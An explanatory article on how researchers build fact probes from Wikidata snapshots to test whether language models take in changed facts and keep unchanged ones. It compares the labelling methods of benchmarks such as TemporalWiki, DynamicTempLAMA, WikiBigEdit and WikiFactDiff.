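# Testing how language models store and update facts with probes built from knowledge-base snapshots

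## What is a fact probe, and what does a knowledge base record?

A fact probe is a short test of whether a language model can supply one particular fact. Researchers usually make probes from a knowledge base, a collection of facts stored as structured records. Wikidata, which volunteers have edited since 2012, is the largest general-purpose knowledge base open to everyone. Its operators publish snapshots, which are complete copies of the records on a given date. By comparing two snapshots, a researcher can find facts that changed between the dates and facts that did not, and test a language model on both.

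The answer to "Who is the British prime minister?" changed when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer. Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, according to the government's profile page, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026). A language model learns facts from its training text, which thins out or stops at a date called the model's knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff in spring 2026 can name Starmer at best. It may name an earlier prime minister instead, since older training text mentions them often and Burnham is the seventh in a decade, by the count of Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026).

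Suppose the developer now updates this model with news from late July. A tester wants to check whether the model names Burnham, and whether it still gives the correct capital of France and the thousands of other facts that the news didn't repeat. Researchers use "plasticity" to mean how well an updated model has taken in changed facts, and "stability" to mean how well it has kept unchanged ones. A crude update can achieve one without the other. For example, a model that names Burnham as the head of every government in the world has the new answer but has lost many old ones.

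Developers have two broad ways of making the update. In continual training, they train the existing model further on newer text or facts, usually in several rounds. In knowledge editing, they alter the model to give a chosen new answer for one fact or a batch of facts, without general retraining. They could also train a fresh model on old and new text together. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, argued against this because it takes enormous computing power and does not guarantee that the model will give the recent answer, as the old text may far outweigh the new. Continual training on a small body of new text takes much less computing power, but it brings the problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new.

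### How Wikidata stores a fact and its past

A triple is one fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Andy Burnham). *Wikidated 1.0* (Schmelzeisen, Dima and Staab, 2021) describes how Wikidata stores such facts. Things and concepts are "items" with numbers that start with Q, and relations are "properties" with numbers that start with P. For example, the writer Douglas Adams is Q42 and date of birth is P569. The object can be another item or a plain value such as a date. Wikidata calls the resulting record a statement, and editors can add references to sources, qualifiers and a rank to it.

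Qualifiers narrow a statement down. The two that matter most for probes are "start time" and "end time". Wikidata's entry *end time (P582)* defines the second as the moment when something ceases to exist "or a statement stops being valid".

Wikidata uses ranks to distinguish between several values for the same property. According to *Help:Ranking*, its guide for editors, every statement starts at normal rank. Preferred rank is for the most current value, or the one that best represents consensus. Deprecated rank is for errors and claims that were never correct, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos. The guide says editors should keep values that were once correct, without deprecating them, and add start and end times. A city's item may therefore list many mayors, with the current one preferred. In *Sort statements (within property group) at least by rank*, a thread on the issue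 tracker Wikimedia Phabricator, one editor described adding the new mayor of Washington, D.C., marking her as preferred and setting the old mayor back to normal, all by hand.

When a fact changes, Wikidata often keeps the old triple. If editors follow the guide, they record the July 2026 change as shown below, with an end time that matches the date of *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* (2026).

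| Value for the UK's head of government | Snapshot of 1 July 2026 | Snapshot of 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keir Starmer | start time July 2024; preferred rank | start time July 2024; end time 20 July 2026; normal rank |
| Andy Burnham | absent | start time 20 July 2026; preferred rank |

G₁ is the set of triples in the July snapshot, and G₂ is the set in the August one. The difference G₂ \ G₁ contains the triples found only in August, including the Burnham triple. The reverse difference, G₁ \ G₂, omits the Starmer triple, which is out of date but appears in both snapshots. Only its end time and lower rank show that it has expired. A tester who compares triples without their qualifiers would therefore classify Starmer's premiership as current.

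The comparison also depends on the type of dump. According to Wikimedia's *RDF binding*, the technical documentation for one family of exports, a "full" dump contains statements of every rank. A "truthy" dump leaves out deprecated statements, and also normal ones wherever a preferred one exists. In truthy dumps the Starmer triple does disappear between July and August, as expected, but only if somebody has set the ranks. Truthy dumps also omit qualifiers, according to a note on Wikimedia Phabricator, so if both names had stayed at normal rank, the August dump would list two heads of government with no dates to tell them apart.

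### From a triple to a fill-in-the-blank sentence

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual way of turning a triple into a test. A database given the query (Dante, born-in, X) returns Florence. The paper's test, LAMA ("language model analysis"), gives a language model the same query as a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and uses the model's guess to measure what it has stored. Under the paper's definition, a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. The format suited BERT, a 2018 Google model originally trained largely by filling in hidden words. The researchers gave the models no further training, so a correct guess had to come from what was already in them.

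The largest part of LAMA consists of 34,039 Wikidata triples under 41 relations. For each relation, the researchers wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They inserted the subject, hid the object, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The model's answer counted as correct if it ranked the right word first. They used only objects that fit into a single token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads and writes as one unit.

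BERT-large, the bigger of two versions, ranked the right object first in 32.3% of the Wikidata probes, averaged over relations. This was close to the 33.8% scored by a conventional system that had extracted its facts from sentences known to state them. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations, such as the one between countries that maintain diplomatic ties. Petroni and colleagues also tested a method that ignores the subject and always gives the most common object for the relation, and it scored about 22% on many-to-many relations. A model can therefore get a good part of its LAMA score by favoring common answers. The researchers cautioned that BERT might have learned which names tend to appear together without "understanding" the sentences.

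Some probes measure how likely a complete sentence is according to the model, rather than having the model produce an answer. They usually do this with perplexity, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives each token given the tokens before it, reversing the sign and taking the exponential. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A lower perplexity means that the text is more likely according to the model.

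### Why a wrong answer does not prove ignorance

A model can fail a probe because it lacks the fact or because the probe's wording did not elicit it. Petroni and colleagues found that a different template worked better for some relations and worse for others, and concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They defended using a single template by comparing it to querying a database, where each relation also has only one name. A user who queries "is-working-for" when the database uses "works-for" gets no result, even though the fact is there.

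Some of BERT-large's recorded mistakes were near misses. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the expected word was "dog" and the model's first choice was "dogs". For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome above the right answer, Florence, although their log probabilities matched to one decimal place. The wording of a prompt can also cause errors. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a ___ by profession", an unclear sentence on which a model may fail even though it would complete "Obama worked as a ___" correctly. To address this, Jiang and colleagues (2020) queried BERT models with a varied set of prompts for each relation, which raised the scores significantly, according to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021).

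A probe score is a lower bound on what the model knows only under LAMA's definition, which counts a lucky guess as knowledge. Under a stricter definition, the score could be too high or too low. This is less of a problem for testing updates. If the tester uses the same sentence before and after the update, a clumsy template handicaps the model both times, so the difference between the two scores is still informative. That difference is misleading if the update also changed how the model responds to that kind of sentence.

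### Adding dates

LAMA's probes carry no dates. One of them reads "Dani Alves plays with ___" and expects Barcelona, which is right for some seasons of that footballer's career and wrong for others. Margatina, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift*, ran into the same problem with the British prime minister. In the autumn of 2022 they asked several versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for the prime minister's surname. The two standard versions gave names of people who had governed between 2010 and 2019. The researchers marked these answers with a question mark and not as errors, since they could have been right at the time of the training data. (A version trained on Twitter posts up to 2019 answered "Boris". The expected word was "Johnson", so under exact scoring a model that had the right man in mind got no credit.)

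In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) built TempLAMA, a test that supplies the date with each query. They needed only one snapshot, from November 2020, because Wikidata keeps former values with their start and end times. They took all facts with a start or end date after 2010 whose subject and object both had Wikipedia pages, about 482,000 in total. They then chose the nine relations in which the most subjects had different objects at different times. For each relation, they wrote a template, filled it with the 1,000 most frequent subjects and made a separate query for every year in which an answer held. If two answers held in the same year, both counted as correct. This produced 50,310 queries over 11 years. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

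Dhingra and colleagues used these queries to test T5, another Google model, in a version with about 740 million parameters. They trained it further on news from 2010 to 2018, once with the year written before each text and once without. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the right answer. On queries about 2010 to 2018, the dated version scored 29.6 and the undated one 28.1. On queries about 2019 and 2020, which the news training didn't cover, the scores were 22.2 and 19.8, respectively. The gains are modest, but the errors fit the researchers' proposed explanation, which they called averaging. If a model is trained on some texts in which LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and others in which he plays for the Lakers, without dates to separate them, it ends up with low confidence in either team. The undated model did worst on answers that had held for less than five years,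 and it often gave the name that was most prominent over the whole period.

Another of their results bears on the lower bound. A T5 model that had not seen the TempLAMA format scored 5.4 on the queries for 2010 to 2018. After a short training on a small share of the queries, it scored 17.8. No subject appeared in both the training and the test queries, so the model could not have learned the test answers directly from this training. It could have learned the form of an answer, such as "Liverpool F.C." rather than "Liverpool", and perhaps which clubs and employers are common. Many of its earlier failures were therefore probably due to format rather than missing knowledge.

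Dated probes are still in use. One row of the *ptc benchmark*, a dataset on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, records that Mathias De Clercq followed Daniël Termont as head of government of the Belgian city of Ghent in 2018, and provides one prompt with a date and one without. Other tests now cover reasoning about time. *TIME* (2026) lists several, including ChronoSense, which includes arithmetic with dates.

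### Invariant, updated and new facts

TempLAMA tests whether a model can match answers to years, but it was not designed to measure what a model loses when it is updated. To study this, Jang and colleagues sorted facts into three groups based on two bodies of text, the one the model first learned from and the newer one used to update it.

- Invariant facts are in the old text, and the new text cannot contradict them. Barack Obama's birthplace is one. So is the club Ronaldo played for in 2010, because the year is fixed.
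- Updated facts have conflicting answers in the two texts. The club Ronaldo plays for, with no year given, changed from Juventus to Manchester United in 2021.
- New facts are in the new text only.

The first group tests stability, and the other two test plasticity. Jang and colleagues also combined the results into a single ratio of facts forgotten to facts updated or gained. A ratio of 1.0 means the model lost one old fact for each one it learned.

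Their groups are very uneven in size. For the invariant facts, they reused 28 of LAMA's Wikidata relations that do not change with time, which gave 17,474 probes. There are only 924 updated facts and 797 strictly new ones because people had to make them. Paid crowd workers picked answerable questions from a machine-generated list and rewrote them as sentences with a gap. Then 11 hired experts checked each one and searched the old web text for an answer. A looser set of 11,177 new facts does not guarantee that the answers are absent from the old text. A score on 17,474 items is more precise than one on 924, so such a test measures forgetting more precisely than updating.

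Snapshots remove most of this labour. Margatina and colleagues extended TempLAMA to 16 relations and wrote code that sorts Wikidata facts, quarter by quarter, into unchanged, updated, new and deleted. TemporalWiki, a 2022 benchmark by Jang and colleagues, labels facts by comparing consecutive snapshots. However, an automatic label shows only that Wikidata's record differs between two dates, whereas the experts had searched the model's own training text for the old answer.

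## How are facts sorted into changed and unchanged?

Researchers can sort facts automatically by comparing two Wikidata snapshots triple by triple, or by using the start and end dates in one snapshot to work out what was true when. The two methods sometimes give opposite labels to the same triple, so a test score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced the labels.

### Comparing two snapshots

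Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *TemporalWiki*, compared monthly snapshots from August to December 2021. Their algorithm goes through the newer snapshot one triple at a time. For each triple it looks up everything that the older snapshot holds on the same subject, and then applies four rules in order:

1. If the older snapshot has nothing on the subject, the triple is changed.
2. If it has the subject but not this relation, the triple is changed.
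3. If it has the same relation with the same object, the triple is unchanged.
4. If it has the relation only with other objects, the triple is changed.

Three of the four rules assign the same label, so the procedure is equivalent to checking whether the older snapshot contains the exact triple. If G₁ is the older set of triples and G₂ the newer one, the unchanged facts are G₁ ∩ G₂ and the changed facts are G₂ \ G₁. "Changed" therefore covers facts that replace an earlier answer and facts that are simply new to Wikidata.

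The table below applies the rules to seven triples from the July and August 2026 snapshots. It assumes editors recorded the change of British prime minister as Wikidata's guide recommends. The novelist Ana Reis and the film *The Long Tide* are invented.

| Triple | In July? | In August? | Rule | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (France, capital, Paris) | yes | yes | 3 | unchanged |
| (United Kingdom, head of government, Andy Burnham) | no | yes | 4 | changed |
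| (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer) | yes | yes, now with an end time | 3 | unchanged |
| (Ana Reis, occupation, screenwriter), added beside "novelist" | no | yes | 4 | changed |
| (Ana Reis, place of death, Lisbon) | no | yes | 2 | changed |
| (*The Long Tide*, instance of, film) | no | yes | 1 | changed |
| (Ana Reis, place of birth, Porto), deleted as an error | yes | no | none | none |

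The algorithm ignores the Starmer triple's new end time, so it sorts the outdated answer with the unchanged facts, which a model is supposed to keep. This is the wrong label for a test of updating, because a model that correctly stopped naming Starmer would score lower on stability.

The screenwriter triple falls under the same rule as the Burnham triple, although Reis's earlier occupation is still correct, so a tester can't assume that a changed fact makes the earlier answer wrong. The deleted birthplace gets no label because the algorithm only goes through the newer snapshot. Jang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not cover deletion, and suggested that later work use deleted statements to remove misinformation from models.

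The problem with Starmer would disappear if the researchers had removed former values before the comparison. They describe no such step and don't mention ranks or end dates. They also don't say whether they used a truthy dump, which would have left out former values wherever editors had marked a newer one as preferred. In one of their published examples, the basketball player Mario Chalmers signed with the Puerto Rican team Indios de Mayagüez in September 2021, and the triple for his new team is among the changed facts. If his former teams, such as the Miami Heat, were still in both sets of triples, the algorithm labelled them unchanged.

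### How 1.2 million changed triples became 1,776 probes

Jang and colleagues wanted to train a model on new text from Wikipedia and then test it on facts in that text. They made the training text by comparing Wikipedia snapshots. They took the full text of articles that were new that month, and only the new paragraphs and changed sentences from articles that already existed. For August to September 2021, this produced 347 million tokens from about 306,000 articles, compared with 4.6 billion tokens and 6.3 million articles in all of English Wikipedia.

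Wikidata edits don't always come with Wikipedia edits, so many changed triples had no counterpart in this text. To find those that did, the researchers first matched Wikipedia articles to Wikidata items. They kept a changed triple only if its subject had an article in the new training text, and an unchanged triple only if its subject had an article anywhere in English Wikipedia. In both cases, the object also had to appear in the article's text.

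They then applied three filters:

- They removed triples in which the subject's name contains the object's name, or the reverse. A probe that asks where the University of Oxford is would give away its answer.
- They removed objects longer than five words.
- They limited each subject to less than 1% of the probes, and each object and each relation to less than 5%.

The result is a set of probes called TWiki-Probes. The table shows how many triples remained after each stage.

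| Months compared, 2021 | Changed: after sorting | After article match | After filters | Unchanged: after sorting | After article match | After filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–September | 1,209,272 | 2,329 | 1,776 | 514,017 | 10,133 | 6,935 |
| September–October | 1,196,806 | 2,621 | 1,982 | 544,708 | 10,625 | 7,340 |
| October–November | 1,572,778 | 1,742 | 1,358 | 460,228 | 10,544 | 7,313 |
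| November–December | 1,653,709 | 3,472 | 1,951 | 463,623 | 10,580 | 7,293 |

The unchanged column holds only a small sample of the unchanged facts, which is why 70% of the triples appear to have changed between August and September. Jang and colleagues put the size of a snapshot at roughly 2.8 billion facts, and explained in a footnote that they randomly sampled 0.1% of "the factual instances" after sorting because most were unchanged. The footnote is ambiguous about which facts they sampled, but the numbers only make sense if they sampled the unchanged ones and kept every changed one. If they had sampled both groups, the 1.2 million changed triples would represent 1.2 billion, more than twice the number of unchanged ones, which would contradict their statement that most facts were unchanged.

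Scaled back up, the 514,017 unchanged triples represent about 514 million, and the changed ones make up roughly 0.2% of the total. (This is still far below 2.8 billion, so the researchers probably left out many kinds of statement before they sorted the rest.)

The fall in the number of changed triples therefore came almost entirely from the article match, not from sampling. About one in 680 remained from the August–September comparison. Wikidata had about 93 million items at the time, so at most 7% of them could have had their own English article, and the articles with new text correspond to only 0.3% of items. The match was easier for unchanged triples because any article would do, and about 2% of the sample passed.

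Such heavy filtering selects for facts that have short answers and concern subjects whose English Wikipedia articles were edited in the same month. This suits the test, because a model's failure to learn a fact that is missing from its training text is not evidence about the training method. But the surviving probes are not a random sample of what changed in Wikidata, let alone in the world, so a good score on them is weak evidence about obscure subjects, long names or facts that Wikipedia's editors were slow to add. The limits on frequent relations also change the mix. In the August–September set, no relation can have more than 88 of the 1,776 changed probes, however common it is among real changes.

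The article match also has gaps, because it requires only that the object's name appear in the text, not that a sentence state the fact. The sentences in the published examples do support their triples, such as one stating that the actor Carlo Alighiero died in Rome on 11 September 2021. But a name such as "Rome" or "Spanish" can appear in an article for other reasons. The match also does not remove former values from the unchanged set. An article on a basketball player usually names the teams he has left, so a triple for one of those teams would pass.

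*TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for repeated training on web text from successive periods, uses a revised version of the method. This version now counts a fact as unchanged if its old and new objects differ only in capitalization, such as "Film" and "film". It also replaces TemporalWiki's rules for extracting triples, which *TiC-LM* describes as unreliable on older data. Removed triples still go into neither set.

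### Reading the dates inside one snapshot

Dhingra and colleagues had already used the second method for TempLAMA, working out the right answers for each year from the dates in one snapshot. Margatina and colleagues extended TempLAMA into DynamicTempLAMA because they wanted to test models retrained every quarter, and a yearly test would have been too coarse.

They kept TempLAMA's nine relations and added seven, including "subclass of", "named after" and "profession". They selected facts and filled in templates as in TempLAMA, but divided the facts from 2019 to mid-2022 into quarters. Again, every answer that held during a quarter counted as correct. For example, Italy's head of government was Giuseppe Conte in the last quarter of 2020, Conte or Mario Draghi in the first quarter of 2021, and Draghi in the second.

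Finally, they compared each quarter with the one before and sorted the facts into unchanged, updated, new and deleted. The paper does not give an exact rule, but a natural reading is as follows. Let A(t) be the set of correct objects for one subject and relation in quarter t.

- The fact is unchanged if A(t) and A(t+1) are the same.
- It is updated if both sets contain something but they differ.
- It is new if A(t) is empty and A(t+1) is not.
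- It is deleted if A(t+1) is empty and A(t) is not.

Under this rule, Italy's single change of government produces two updates, since Draghi joins the set in one quarter and Conte leaves it in the next. The rule would also explain the deleted facts, which Margatina and colleagues found hard to interpret because they could not see why facts should disappear from Wikidata. Those facts may still be there. When a footballer's last contract ends and he joins no other club, his record stays in Wikidata but the set of current answers becomes empty.

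The paper gives conflicting sizes for these groups. According to the dataset description, updated facts make up about 95% of the main version and unchanged facts 1.8%, but according to the results section, the test sets contain "almost exclusively unchanged facts". The counts in the appendix support the results section. Unchanged facts make up between 90.2% and 98.5% of each quarter's items, and updated facts between 0.7% and 3.3%. Across all 13 quarters, 2,073 of the 113,332 items (1.8%) are updated facts, so the researchers evidently swapped the two labels in the dataset description.

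The number of facts in each group limits what the test can measure. The main version, which allows answers of up to five tokens, has about 160 updated facts per quarter. Margatina and colleagues also made a version with only single-token answers, as in LAMA. It loses about 95% of the items and contains only 18 updated facts across the 13 quarters, with none in three of them, so an average score on it almost entirely measures stability.

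The mix of subjects is also narrow. Two relations, "member of sports team" and "position held", supply more than half of the items, while "subclass of" supplies five. Nearly all the relations can change, so many unchanged facts are like "this player is still at the same club". The unchanged set in TWiki-Probes could include facts from any relation that survived the filters.

Dates help only if editors enter them. Without an end date, a former value looks current until someone corrects the record. One published example from DynamicTempLAMA gives Lord Blackwell as the chair of Lloyds Banking Group in the second quarter of 2022, although Robin Budenberg had succeeded him at the start of 2021.

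### WikiUpdate

In *AKEW*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) used dates to build WikiUpdate, a dataset for testing knowledge editing on real changes. Earlier tests mostly used invented facts, such as that the truck maker Iveco produced the iPhone 5.

They started with a Wikidata dump from September 2023 and chose 1 April 2021 as the cutoff. They kept relations such as "head coach", whose objects are other items, and left out those whose objects are identifiers or coordinates. For each subject and relation, they picked the object with the latest start date overall and the one with the latest start date before the cutoff. If the two differed, they recorded an update from the earlier object to the later one. They also discarded records with impossible dates, such as an end date before the start date.

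For the British prime minister, the rule selects Boris Johnson, who took office in July 2019, and Rishi Sunak, who took office in October 2022. The record therefore shows a change from Johnson to Sunak and omits Liz Truss, who governed for the seven weeks between them. The omission doesn't matter if the aim is to give a model the latest answer, but a tester checking whether the model still gives outdated answers would need Truss's name too.

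WikiUpdate's rule, as Wu and colleagues describe it, doesn't check whether the earlier value has ended, which matters for relations with several correct answers at once. In DynamicTempLAMA, for example, the footballer Alex Morgan plays for both Orlando Pride and the United States national team in late 2021. If a player was at a club before April 2021 and first joined a national team in 2022, WikiUpdate's rule would treat the national team as a replacement for the club, even if the player never left the club.

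Wu and colleagues then looked for text that states each new fact. They took the opening summaries of the Wikipedia pages on the subject and the object, used ChatGPT to check whether the text matched the triple, and removed mismatches by hand. This left 1,067 updates, each with the old object, the new object and their dates. WikiUpdate has no counterpart to the unchanged facts in TWiki-Probes, so it measures whether an edit succeeds but not whether it damages the model's knowledge of other facts. They list the lack of tests on unrelated facts among their limitations.

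### What each method catches and misses

| Case | Comparing two snapshots | Reading dates in one snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| A new value replaces an old one, and editors enter both dates | Labels the new value changed, but may label the old one unchanged | Finds both values and the date of the change |
| Editors add a new value without dates | Labels it changed | Misses it |
| Editors add an old fact late | Labels it changed | Places it in the period when it held, if it has dates |
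| A value begins and ends between the two dates compared | Misses it, or labels it changed after it has expired | Can find it, though WikiUpdate's rule skips it |
| Editors delete a statement | Gives it no label | Has no record of it |
| A fact without dates stays the same | Labels it unchanged | Leaves it out |

Comparing snapshots covers far more kinds of fact than relying on start dates, because it includes facts that editors have no reason to give a start date, such as Carlo Alighiero's place of death. When Jang and colleagues drew 500 changed facts from Wikidata for a separate purpose, the sample covered 140 relations, compared with 16 in DynamicTempLAMA. However, comparing snapshots counts every edit as a change, including corrections and late additions, so testers then have to separate these from real events.

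Reading dates lets a tester use information that editors added later. The dump behind WikiUpdate dates from more than two years after the cutoff, so editors had time to fill in changes from 2021 that a snapshot taken that spring would have lacked. The tester can also choose the interval afterwards, whereas a comparison of snapshots is limited to the dates when they were taken. *WiDiff* (Cortés, 2026) gives the example of DBpedia, a knowledge base made from Wikipedia's information boxes. DBpedia publishes snapshots every four months, and changes between them are lost. *WiDiff* avoids this for Wikidata by extracting changes from the edit history, which records every revision.

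DynamicTempLAMA doesn't match each fact to a body of text, as TemporalWiki does. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) adds this to the original TempLAMA by pairing each question with the first version of the subject's Wikipedia page from the year after the one the question asks about. For example, a question about LeBron James's team in 2014 comes with his page as it stood in January 2015, by which time editors had probably added the answer.

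Testers can also combine the two methods by removing expired values from each snapshot before comparing them. In the British example, the July snapshot then contains only Starmer and the August one only Burnham. G₂ \ G₁ gives the new answer and G₁ \ G₂ the outdated one, so neither ends up among the unchanged facts. This works only if an editor has entered Starmer's end date by 1 August. Otherwise, both names remain in the August snapshot, and the Starmer triple counts as unchanged again.

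## Did the world change, or only the record?

A difference between two snapshots shows only that someone edited Wikidata between the two dates. The edit may record an event, such as a change of prime minister. But editors also add facts that have been true for years, correct mistakes, vandalize records and move items from one category to another. To test whether a model's knowledge is up to date, a tester has to pick out the edits that record real events.

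### Edits without events

Between two snapshots, category changes can outnumber real events. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared Wikidata dumps from April 2021 and April 2023 and found that most differences came from changes to the schema, the system of categories and relations that organizes the items. For example, editors had reclassified the *Encyclopédie*, an 18th-century French reference work, from "encyclopedia" to "written work". A model that still called it an encyclopedia would fail a probe built from this difference, even though the book itself had not changed.

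MQuAKE-T is a dataset that tests whether a model can reason with a fact after an edit. The researchers wanted it to contain real changes, so they hand-picked six relations in which a difference between the two Wikidata dumps was most likely to match an event. All the changes concern who holds a position. For example, the UK's head of government was Boris Johnson in the first dump and Rishi Sunak in the second. The researchers joined each change to other Wikidata facts in a chain, so that a new prime minister also changes the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" They discarded chains with a fact that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could not recall. This left 1,868 chains, of which 1,421 consist of two facts, and ChatGPT wrote three questions for each chain.

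Picking relations by hand excludes most category changes, but it also excludes every event outside the chosen relations. *BlindToChange* (2026), which tests whether AI agents look for recent changes when a task calls for it, is narrower still, using only deaths (2,078) and ends of terms in office (751) dated between February and June 2026. Both kinds of event come with a date, so a tester can easily exclude a death from 1990 that an editor entered this year.

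Late additions are common because much of Wikidata comes from bulk imports. Cortés found that 84% of the 8 million astronomical objects in the edit history had never been updated after their data was first entered. Of the changes to their values, 89% created a new statement. For 45 million scholarly articles, that share was 91%, and bots made 70% of the revisions. Comparing snapshots from before and after such an import labels every triple about a star as changed, even if astronomers catalogued the star decades ago. Wikidata's item for Africa was created on 29 October 2012, so comparing snapshots from before and after that date would classify the continent as new.

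Corrections are hard to distinguish from changes in the world. When an editor replaces a wrong birthplace with the right one, the subject and relation stay the same and the object changes, just as they do when a city gets a new mayor. But unlike the previous mayor, the wrong birthplace was never a correct answer, so a tester who collects outdated answers from differences between snapshots will also collect errors.

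A single act of vandalism can produce two false changes. If a snapshot contains a vandalized value, comparing it with the previous snapshot shows a change to the false value, and comparing it with the next one, after the value has been restored, shows a change back. Researchers have worked on detecting vandalism since at least 2015, when Heindorf and colleagues published a collection of revisions for that purpose, according to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025). Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem in *EMERGE*, a dataset for systems that update a knowledge base from text, by discarding edits that other editors quickly reversed. They could identify these edits because they rebuilt the snapshots from revision logs.

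The problem Zhong and colleagues described persists. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, Zhao and Takeda (2025) still found classification errors and overly general categories in the domains they checked, and every repair will create another difference between snapshots. *LiveSearchBench* (2025), a test of models that can search, pools insertions and updates between two Wikidata snapshots. It warns that the raw difference may contain "noisy or underspecified triples" and filters out ambiguous names and incomplete records. These filters make the questions clearer, but a question can still be about an old fact that was only recently added to Wikidata.

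*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and keeps only triples whose object changed from one copy to the next. This excludes facts about subjects that are new to the record, but a correction or a new category can also change a triple's object when nothing in the world has changed.

### WikiBigEdit and its undated changes

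Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, wanted far more changes than anyone could pick by hand. Their dataset, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 pairs of questions and answers from Wikidata snapshots taken between February and July 2024. The snapshots divide the period into eight intervals, which contribute between 26,790 and 121,754 pairs each. An automatic pipeline with seven steps produces them:

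1. It compares each new snapshot with the one before and sorts triples into unchanged and changed.
2. It removes circular triples, names in non-Roman characters, names that are a single character or longer than about five words, and any combination of subject and relation that has several objects.
3. It pairs each changed triple with a similar one that has a different object, to test whether an update damages related knowledge.
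4. It joins two changed triples when the object of one is the subject of the other. This works for about 3.9% of them.
5. GPT-3.5 turns the triples into questions and answers, and GPT-4o-mini does the same for the joined ones.
6. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each question, once plainly and once in the style of a character such as a detective or a pirate.
7. A last filter checks that each question contains the subject and the relation without giving away the answer, and that the answer contains the right object.

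None of these steps checks when a fact became true. Thede and colleagues define the changed set as "updated or newly added information", which is in effect TemporalWiki's rule. One of their questions is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the 12th century, and another is about which continent the Russian city of Krasnodar is in. They illustrate the fourth step by joining (podcast, named after, iPod) to (iPod, manufacturer, Apple). That step uses only changed triples, so if the example comes from the dataset, both facts must have counted as changes in 2024, although podcasts got their name some twenty years earlier.

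Thede and colleagues had dates for 10,409 of the pairs, about 2% of the total. Many of the dates fall in 2024, but others are from well before the interval in which the edit appeared, and the researchers' analysis by year goes back to 1800. Five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters did about equally well on facts from 1800 to 2022, and markedly worse on those from 2023 and 2024. This is what one would expect if many of the older "changes" were already in the models' training text.

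We can't use the dated pairs to estimate the share of real events in the other 98%. Editors have much more reason to date a term of office than a city's continent, so dated facts are probably more likely to be events than undated ones.

The second step may also discard real events. When a city gets a new mayor, editors who follow Wikidata's guide keep the old one, which leaves two objects for the same subject and relation. The filter removes this change if it counts every value in the newer snapshot, but keeps it if it counts only the new values. Facts that never had more than one value pass either way, including many old facts that someone has just entered for the first time.

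"Changed" in WikiBigEdit means that a triple is in the newer snapshot and was not in the older one. This is often enough for the researchers' main purpose, which was to test whether editing methods can put hundreds of thousands of facts into a model in successive batches. A fact that the model lacks is worth adding whether it is recent or centuries old. But the label doesn't show that a fact is recent or that an earlier answer is out of date, so a high score is weak evidence that a model's knowledge reflects recent changes in the world.

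### How WikiFactDiff separates events from edits

The strictest published rules for separating changes in the world from changes in the record are in an older dataset, *WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024). It compares Wikidata on 4 January 2021 (T_old) and 27 February 2023 (T_new). The rules use both the differences between triples and the dates in the qualifiers, and they discard unexplained changes.

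They began by cleaning both snapshots, since many apparent changes are artefacts of how Wikidata stores its data:

- They removed deprecated statements, relations that serve only to manage Wikimedia's projects, web addresses, and identifiers from other databases.
- They removed geographical coordinates, because tiny rounding differences made identical locations look different.
- They kept the time qualifiers (start time, end time and point in time) for later use and dropped triples that need any other qualifier to make sense. For example, a review score of 83% for the film *Se7en* means little without the name of the reviewer, Rotten Tomatoes.
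- They kept only entities with a Wikipedia article, or in rare cases part of one. This excludes most imported stars and scholarly articles.
- For relations that allow one value at a time, such as population, they kept only the most recent measurement in each snapshot. They identified these relations from the constraints that Wikidata itself records.

The researchers then grouped the triples by subject and relation and treated each group as one update, because values often have to change together. For example, it would make no sense to remove Japan's old population from a model without adding the new one. In the group for Cristiano Ronaldo's teams, Juventus is obsolete, the Saudi club Al-Nassr is new and the Portuguese national team is static (unchanged). WikiUpdate's rule cannot represent such a case because it picks only one earlier and one later value.

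An entity counts as new only if it is absent from the older snapshot and has a creation date (such as a date of birth, publication or official opening) after T_old. ChatGPT qualifies because its inception date is 30 November 2022. Without the date condition, old villages and long-dead painters would also count as new if editors had only recently filled in their items.

Finally, each triple gets its label from the first matching rule in a fixed-order list. The rules treat a fact with no start date as having always been true, and one with no end date as still true. They treat a fact with a single date, such as a population count, as starting on that date. The table gives the main rules in simplified form.

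| What the record shows | Label |
|---|---|
| The subject is a new entity | new |
| The subject appears only in the newer snapshot, but has no creation date after T_old | unknown |
| A date of death or burial is the only value, appears only in the newer snapshot and falls between T_old and T_new | new |
| A date of death or burial fails any of these conditions | unknown |
| The start date is later than the end date | unknown |
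| The fact ended before T_old | ignore |
| The fact started before T_old and still held at T_new | static |
| The fact started before T_old and ended between the two dates | obsolete |
| The fact started and ended between the two dates | ignore |
| The fact started between the two dates and still held at T_new | new |
| No rule fits | unknown |

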